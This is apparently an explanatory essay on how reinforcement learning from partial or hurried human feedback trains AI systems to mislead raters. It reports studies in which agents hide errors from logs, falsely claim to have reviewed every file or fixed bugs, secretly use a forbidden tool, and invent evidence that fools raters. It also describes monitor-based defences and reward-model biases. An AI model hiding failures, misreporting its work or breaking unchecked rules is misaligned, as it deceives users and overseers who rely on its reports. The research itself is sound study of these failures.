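A success gives a total of 11 with either kind of logging. A visible failure gives 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure gives −5, but the rater values the quiet log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. On average, trying CUDA with normal logging is worth 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. Trying it with hidden errors is worth only 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

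Hiding looks better than normal logging whenever the rater values the quiet log above −4. With a penalty of $r$ for hiding, this happens if the rater thinks the probability that a quiet log hides a failure is below $5/(5+r)$. At a penalty of 1 the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that a quiet log hides a failure will still train the agent to hide failures.

### Why suspicion is not enough

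More suspicion helps in this example. At 90%, the agent learns the best policy, which is to install CUDA with normal logging. But suspicion causes a different problem when the best policy also leaves a quiet log.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after the drivers, and the rater's suspicion is 90%. Lang and colleagues' formulas then give the following values:

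| After the drivers, the agent | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The first two columns of numbers show the earlier case, and the last two show the new one. In the new case, stopping looks terrible to the rater, who suspects a hidden failure. RLHF therefore produces overjustification, training the agent to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

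Making the raters more or less suspicious wouldn't fix this. Trying to install CUDA with errors hidden always looks better to them than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping, while a success is visible. When the chance of success is above zero and below a third, stopping is the best policy, but ordinary RLHF never selects it.

A second example uses the opposite kind of logging. The agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python package. By default the log records only errors, so an empty log can mean success. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which proves that NumPy is installed, but the rater dislikes reading it. Installing Python earns 1 point and installing NumPy adds 5. The detailed log subtracts 1 when the installation works, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. If NumPy installs half the time, the best policy is to try it with the default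 log, which earns 3 points on average.

A trusting rater who sees a quiet log is 90% sure that NumPy is installed and values the log at 5.5. The agent can get this rating every time by stopping after it installs Python, so it never installs NumPy. A suspicious rater is only 10% sure and values the same log at 1.5, so the agent learns to produce the detailed log instead. RLHF switches between these two policies when the rater is 30% sure, and it never reaches the best policy. Trying to install NumPy with the default log always appears worse than not trying, because a success looks the same as stopping and a failure looks worse.

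A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that would avoid all these problems, because $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ even if the rater saw no observations. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The policy keeps changing during training, so the rater's knowledge of it would have to keep up, and the rater can't tell from quiet logs how often failures are missing from them.

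### Recovering the true reward

Changing the rater's beliefs is hard, so Lang and colleagues ask what a trainer could do by accounting for them. If the trainer knows what the rater saw and what probability the rater gave to each explanation, the learning algorithm can look for a true return that would have produced the rater's choices, given those beliefs.

In the NumPy example this works. The trusting rater values the quiet log at 5.5. Other logs have only one possible explanation, and comparing them shows what Python alone is worth. For instance, the rater's choices between a visible NumPy failure with Python and one without it show how much Python adds. Once the algorithm knows that stopping after Python is worth 1, it can solve for the value $x$ of a quiet success:

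$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,x = 5.5, \qquad \text{so } x = 6$$

This is the correct value, and the agent now learns to install NumPy with the default log.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent threw away error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Both are really worth 11, but the rater would make the same choices if success with hidden errors were worth 21 and success with normal logging were worth 1, because the average would still be 11. No number of labels can distinguish these two sets of values, and a policy trained on the second set would hide its errors.

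Lang and colleagues call the part of the return that the labels leave undetermined the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible log. In symbols it is $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, where $\mathbf{B}$ turns returns into the rater's averages and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ turns rewards for states into returns. If the only such change is zero, the labels determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, the trainer has to choose among the returns that fit the labels on other grounds, and Lang and colleagues construct a case where some of those returns lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

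Lang and colleagues tested the method in four settings of the two installation examples. The raters and tasks were simulated, and the algorithm received exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences instead of a limited sample of labels. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings. The version that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, the agent still hid its errors because of the ambiguity. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, which they attributed to luck. The experiments therefore confirm that the mathematics works as intended but provide no evidence about human raters.

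### When the trainer is wrong about the rater

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity and the assumed beliefs are off by a small enough amount, the error in the recovered return is at most proportional to that amount. The multiplier depends on the task and can be large when quite different returns would lead to almost the same choices.

A large error in the assumed trust can undo the repair. Suppose the rater in the NumPy example is the suspicious one, who values a quiet log at 1.5, but the trainer assumes a trusting one. The algorithm solves $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,x = 1.5$ and values a quiet success at about 1.6 instead of 6. It then trains the agent to produce the detailed log, as ordinary RLHF would. This rater's actual trust is 10%, and the trainer would have to assume a trust below 12.5% to get the right policy. Assuming too little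 trust is harmless here, because it only makes a quiet success look more valuable than it is.

The model also idealises the rater as someone who weighs every possible history of the task and calculates an average, with no limit on time or skill. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. They also point out that people do not form beliefs over whole histories of a complicated system. For someone rating the robot hand, the one belief that mattered was probably that the hand had hold of the object.

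Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, rebuild the theory around such beliefs. They describe behaviour by features, such as whether the hand grasps the object, and assume that its value is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater judges by the strengths they believe the features have. If a trainer knows that the rater thought the hand was grasping the object when it was only blocking the camera, the trainer can credit the positive feedback to grasping, and the policy would then learn to grasp.

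This version covers lack of skill as well as missing information. A rater may see an entire mathematical proof and still misjudge whether it is correct, and the theory treats that as another mistaken belief about a feature. But the labels can still fail to reveal what raters value. If raters believe that a hand moves smoothly exactly when they believe it grasps the object, their choices can't show which of the two they like.

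The trainer doesn't need the rater's exact list of features either. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model works if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that fits the rater's true beliefs, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because the rater's concepts may be simple combinations of the AI model's concepts. They did not test this proposal experimentally, and a richer substitute can make ambiguity more likely because it has more values to determine.

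Lang and colleagues mention two other options that avoid modelling raters' beliefs. One is to combine a few expensive labels from raters who see everything with many cheap labels from raters who don't. The other is to let raters question the agent about what happened, which helps only if the agent answers honestly. Neither option accounts for what happens after the task ends. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this limit by considering later outcomes.

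### When the agent writes the report

In Lang and colleagues' model, the log depends only on what happened, and the agent can't simply tell the rater that an installation worked. They left out that possibility, which they described as more speculative. Coding agents now routinely tell users that their work succeeded in a written report at the end of a long task, and many users read little else.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. They counted an agent as deceptive if its report suggested success when its actions had failed. When agents couldn't open a file they needed, they answered without mentioning the failure between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi K2) of the time. In another test, where the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was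 available, GLM-4.5 used the other file without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents invented a document and saved it under the name of the file they had failed to download.

These models are now old, and the researchers had deliberately made the tasks impossible. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on achievable tasks. They asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files small enough to fit in each model's working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim to have reviewed everything, and another 27.5% ended with a report that didn't mention the unread files.

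Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew to check further. Smyth and colleagues warn against generalising these rates because they used only five scenarios, which they designed to be demanding.

Misleading reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the record of what the agent did, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session from the same collection, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist. The errors came back because the new code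 discarded every instruction to create a table.

A rater who sees only such reports would rate the confident one higher, so the theory predicts these failures. But none of the three studies tested whether ratings caused them. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that graders may have rewarded reports that sounded successful when the work was incomplete, which is the problem Lang and colleagues describe. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its o3 model. The second is that the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training then never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, so a model could learn to make the claim without any grader being fooled.

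*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training with automated rewards instead of human raters. Three small models answered questions using a search tool, and they also had access to a forbidden tool that provided correct answers. Before training, the models used the forbidden tool in fewer than 1% of cases. After training that rewarded only the visible outcome, they used it in 99.7% to 100% of cases, but they presented the forbidden material as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15%.

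This is strong evidence that rewarding only the outcome can teach agents to break rules that the reward doesn't check, at least when breaking them is easy and useful. The evidence on deception is more mixed. Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all their tasks, but on their role-playing task, one model's rate of deception fell from 69.0% to 30.9%.

The remedy adds a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of the agent's actions and looks for deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each report of deception, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The monitor keeps training alongside the agent. With this setup, use of the forbidden tool fell to 0%, and the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before any training.

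Monitors that did not adapt worked much less well, because training reinforced whatever they failed to catch. The verifier also had to check that the passages a monitor quoted were in the record. In a version without this check, it approved about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

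## Answers and programs judged in a few minutes

Raters could not have found a hidden failure in the installer's log, however long they studied it. In many other rating jobs, raters have all the evidence but not enough time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training affects people's judgement in this situation. They trained small language models with RLHF, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training within three or ten minutes.

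### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was reading comprehension, with passages from a public dataset called QuALITY. They averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so reading one in full might take a quarter of an hour. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer.

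In the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These raters had three minutes to look at the passage, the question and the model's argument, and decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own inputs. All the raters practised first, and Wen and colleagues dropped those who did badly or cheated. Raters also earned more for correct verdicts, $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task. They probably had more reason to be careful than most paid annotators.

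Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). True correctness predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

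### Approval without accuracy

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but people approved of the outputs more often and judged them less well.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
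| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters did worse than chance at judging the model's answers after it was trained with the task-specific reward model. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

The raters were still making an effort when they judged the trained model. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the overall rise was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the weakest statistically (p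 = 0.049) because it rests on ten people.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading outputs.

Before training, the reading model often made its wrong answers easy to spot by defending one answer and then the other, or by inventing evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it argued consistently for its choice, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics for a wrong answer about academic publishing, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even a rater who looked them up.

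After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater had written. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading the code and relied on their tests. In one pair, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test the rater tried. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that the reward required passing only easy tests, and raters also wrote easy tests.

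Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The method had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

### A reward model that had not read the passage

Wen and colleagues present their training as a standard RLHF pipeline with nothing meant to encourage misleading outputs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after reading the code. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

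The training code also cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, so the model didn't see most of it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged about 87% of them too short to settle the question. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and got no reliable reward for finding it, so it had little to learn except how to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

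They then fixed the set-up with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

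Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the missing information as deliberate, since human judges often can't read everything either, but object that the paper never mentions it. The defence has some merit, but a hurried rater with the passage on the screen can look up a suspicious quotation, which this reward model could not do. The reading experiment is therefore closer to partial observability than to haste, with the reward model rather than the rater lacking information.

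In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters. The original study's main finding was that mistakes made after training fooled people more often than mistakes made before it, and nobody knows whether this is true of the repaired model's remaining mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

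The programming task is better evidence about the effect of haste, because its reward imitated what raters did in ten minutes. But that reward was a fixed rule about two tests rather than a learned reward model, and here too the problem description was cut off in about a third of cases. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code for reasons unrelated to the raters. The human results therefore show that a model trained on a poor reward can become much better at getting hurried people to accept wrong work, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a well-run RLHF project.

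### What people in a hurry go by

If raters can't check the work itself, they have to judge it by something else. Three earlier studies each identified one such shortcut.

The oldest example is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Paid raters chose the best of four summaries about 60,000 times for each dataset, and the researchers retrained the reward model as the policy improved. By the end, the policy mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the source.

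Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But they slightly preferred summaries made by an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text. This is hard to explain if they were judging how well a summary captured the whole text.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. If so, raters were right to prefer the copied text, and the researchers' instructions were incomplete. But this doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspect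 that some raters mainly checked whether the text was copied, which takes seconds, whereas checking a paraphrase means reading the article. The researchers didn't notice this in time, partly because labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived.

Raters can also rely on tone instead of checking an answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score outputs for quality and another mark specific errors in them. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less.

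In a second experiment, the researchers gave several models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

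Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues note that this doesn't show which causes which, since a good answer may come across as more confident. The comparison with their own error checks is stronger evidence, though they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

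These crowdworkers were paying attention, since they rated answers the researchers had slipped in from a different request lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression seems to have influenced judgements that should have been separate.

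### How a slight preference for length takes over

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to a shortcut after a reward model has been trained on the labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and conversations in which a program had produced both the better and worse replies (RLCD). RLHF made the answers longer in all three, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

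To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. If training improves the content, the reward should rise even among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, this within-group improvement made up only 2% of the total gain in reward. It made up 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

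The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers were as short after training as before, which left few of similar length to compare. With a stronger drift penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, but length still accounted for most of the gain.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were simulated raters built from AI models, which may favour long answers. Such a preference can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer still. The researchers think the drift penalty prevented padding, so the easiest way to write more was to add description.

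Raters preferred longer answers only slightly, choosing the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons. Yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Throughout training, the model gave similar scores to the two answers in most pairs. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, even in pairs where the raters had chosen the other answer. Length is easy to detect in every pair, while the other reasons for a preference vary from one question to the next.

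Training the policy then magnifies the preference again. Suppose a reward model learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time. Its reward for a long answer would be just 0.23 higher than for a short one. But the drift penalty in these experiments corresponds to β = 25, so by the exact solution given earlier, a policy that initially wrote long answers half the time would end up writing them more than 99% of the time.

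Removing the length bias was difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides a preference for length. Balancing worked much better on Stack. The trained model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the simulated raters preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Penalising length during training often stopped the reward from rising.

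### The same biases in current reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which longer answers scored higher when the extra words added information, and in which the effect of length flattened out beyond roughly 100 tokens. Some of the correlation between length and score is therefore legitimate, and removing all of it would penalize thorough answers. The flattening also suggests that length explains less of the difference in score between two long answers than Singhal and colleagues' results might suggest.

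According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models also treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, which encourages a policy to replace hedged answers with confident ones whether or not the confidence is justified. This would be expected if raters like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers supplied the labels.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lists three earlier methods that mainly address length bias. But *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias can redirect the optimisation pressure towards another. It cites a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, who found that a reward model internally represents exploits based on length and on sycophancy in nearly the same way. When they trained a policy to exploit only one of the two, it also exploited the other more.

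*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all five reward models it tested favoured agreement with the user, though the four newer ones did so much less than the older one. The bias was also hard to correct with simple changes to the models' internal representations, because the signals for agreement and quality lay along the same direction.

Reward models can learn a shortcut that doesn't come from a human weakness. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* planted flattering phrases in part of a preference dataset, so that flattery often but not always went with the better answer. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model was generally less accurate than the alternatives, particularly when there were many planted phrases.

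### Errors that more raters can't fix

As the import job showed, more labels average out random mistakes but not a shortcut that raters share. Once more than half the raters fall for a wrong argument, adding raters makes a majority vote more likely to accept it. Wen and colleagues' figures for the task-specific reward model illustrate this, if we assume for simplicity that every wrong argument fools the same share of raters and that they judge independently. Before training, that share was 41%, so a majority vote of three raters would accept 37% of wrong arguments, and a vote of 25 would accept 18%. After training, the share was 65.1%, so three raters would accept 72% and 25 would accept 94%. In reality, some arguments fool nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, so the true figures would be less extreme.

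Training also tends to exploit the errors that raters share, because a trick that works on most raters raises the average reward much more than one that works on one rater in twenty. Hurried raters' mistakes are partly random before training, but they tend to be less so afterwards, when the outputs come from a policy that has been selected for approval over many rounds.

Many of the standard checks on raters look for disagreement. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for language models, describes statistics that measure how much raters agree, methods that estimate how reliable each rater is, and models that treat people's choices as rational but noisy. None of these would detect the problem if all the raters trusted a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed well about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect), yet the same kind of crowdworker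 missed many of the errors the researchers found.

Comparing labels with a careful answer, instead of with each other, reveals a shortcut that raters share. Ziegler and colleagues compared their own choices with those of paid raters. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the paid raters only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Random error could explain some of that gap, but not a gap that remains after many labels are averaged.

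Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be accurate. But Wen and colleagues' raters had training and bonuses and still accepted most of the wrong arguments, so neither makes up for too little time. Raters need enough time to label carefully, or an AI critic to help them check. Spot checks by developers are a weaker safeguard than they seem because, as Wen and colleagues warn, a developer who skims a few outputs can be persuaded in the same way as the raters.

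## Chatbot Arena votes and the effect of uneven attention

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request and get answers from two unnamed models, side by side. They decide for themselves how long to look at the answers, then vote for one model or declare a tie, and only then learn which models they were. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues count over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models, and list Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that have adopted the platform.

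Chatbot Arena voters have one advantage over most paid raters because they wrote the request and know what they wanted. But nobody trains them or pays them to be right, and people who ask a question often can't tell whether the answer is correct.

The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, but it gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. It looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. (The published scores are on a larger scale than the rewards described earlier, with numbers above 1,000.)

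### Separating style from substance

In August 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with much larger models, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was 16th. Many users found this hard to reconcile with their own experience. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tests whether writing style explains the rankings.

LMSYS added four features to the regression: the length of the answers and the number of headers, lists and bold passages in each. Each feature enters as a relative difference,

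$$\frac{f_{\text{left}} - f_{\text{right}}}{f_{\text{left}} + f_{\text{right}}}$$

which LMSYS then rescaled so that the four are comparable. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a difference of only 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. The regression estimates how much each feature adds to the log-odds of winning, and the models' scores then reflect whatever the four features leave unexplained.

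Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists.

| Model | Original rank | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
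|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On difficult requests, some models moved further. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Others, such as Grok-2-mini, moved less. A version of GPT-4o stayed first in every ranking.

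This shows that votes correlate with length and formatting, but not that voters were wrong to prefer them. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Answers that explain their reasoning step by step are longer and may also be correct more often. The regression would then attribute to length some votes that were won by correctness, and the adjusted ranking would be unfair to thorough models. Style also isn't the only explanation for GPT-4o-mini's rank. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, examines the model's matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and finds that GPT-4o-mini has a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

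### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which placed second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison first assumed the score was for the released model, then added a correction when he noticed the wording.

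LMArena, as the site called itself by then, added the downloadable version a few days later. It ranked 32nd, according to an 11 April post included in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contested votes with the answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the Llama 4 answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

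In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models. Meta had labelled the model "Experimental" but didn't say that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

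The two versions of the model ranked 30 places apart, and the published answers suggest that style accounts for part of the gap. How much is unknown, because Meta didn't disclose what else differed between the versions. The experimental version may also have been more pleasant to talk to in ways that voters had good reason to like. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended LMArena's analysis to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. Those effects are also hard to attribute to style alone, because positive answers may also be better ones.

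### A default plus attention times the difference

Style control treats a long answer as having a bonus that is independent of its quality. Xing's model includes such a bonus, but also lets the quality difference itself count for more in some comparisons than in others. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing the first output over the second as

$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the true difference, meaning the difference in deliberative reward. The attention multiplier $a$ is zero or more. The default $d$ is a pull, unrelated to Δ, towards one of the outputs, for example because it is on the left or has a familiar format.

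The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people stop gathering information when it costs more than it is worth. The rater chooses how much to look, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] - \kappa\, I(\text{evidence};\,\text{choice})$$

The rater gets a higher payoff for choosing the better output, and $\kappa$ measures how hard information is to get. The mutual information $I$ is zero if the rater chooses the same way whatever the evidence shows, and it grows as the choice follows the evidence more closely. In the solution, $a$ equals $1/\kappa$, so a difference that is hard to find gets a small multiplier. The default reflects how often the rater would pick each output overall. This derivation holds only under particular conditions, and Xing treats the formula as an assumption that the theory motivates.

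The formula makes the distinction between "hard because close" and "hard because hidden" precise. With no default, raters choose the better of two outputs 55% of the time if the outputs differ by 0.22 and raters see the difference clearly ($a = 1$), or if they differ by 2.2 and raters hardly notice ($a = 0.1$). The labels are the same, but in the second case the trainer is about to ignore a difference ten times as large. For the import job, with a default of 1 in favour of the confident closing message, raters would choose the real repair only 31% of the time.

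Without defaults, equally low attention everywhere is harmless, because the reward model learns the true values multiplied by $a$. But if each output has its own fixed bonus, for instance for length, the reward model can fit the choices perfectly while learning the true value plus the bonus. The bonus can then rank a worse output first without the fit revealing a problem. LMSYS could remove the length bonus from the Arena scores only because it assumed that length has no value of its own.

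### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when there are no defaults and most raters choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, three outputs A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Dividing these by the true differences gives the multipliers:

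| Pair | True difference | Multiplier $a$ | Log-odds | Fitted difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −⅔ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 2⅔ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 3⅓ε |

B and C might be the same short answer, except that C leaves out an obviously important sentence. A might be a longer answer with a different structure, which makes it hard to compare with either. Raters then easily notice that B is better than C, but have difficulty noticing that A is better than both.

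No set of scores can reproduce these log-odds. If A scores ε more than B, and B scores 5ε more than C, then A has to score 6ε more than C, but the raters' choices put that difference at ε. The Bradley-Terry fit has to compromise. When the log-odds are small, choice probabilities are nearly a straight-line function of them, so with equal numbers of labels for each pair the fit amounts to least squares. Setting C's score to 0, it finds the scores $x$ for A and $y$ for B that minimise

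$$(x - y - \varepsilon)^2 + (x - \varepsilon)^2 + (y - 5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$2x - y = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2y - x = 4\varepsilon$$

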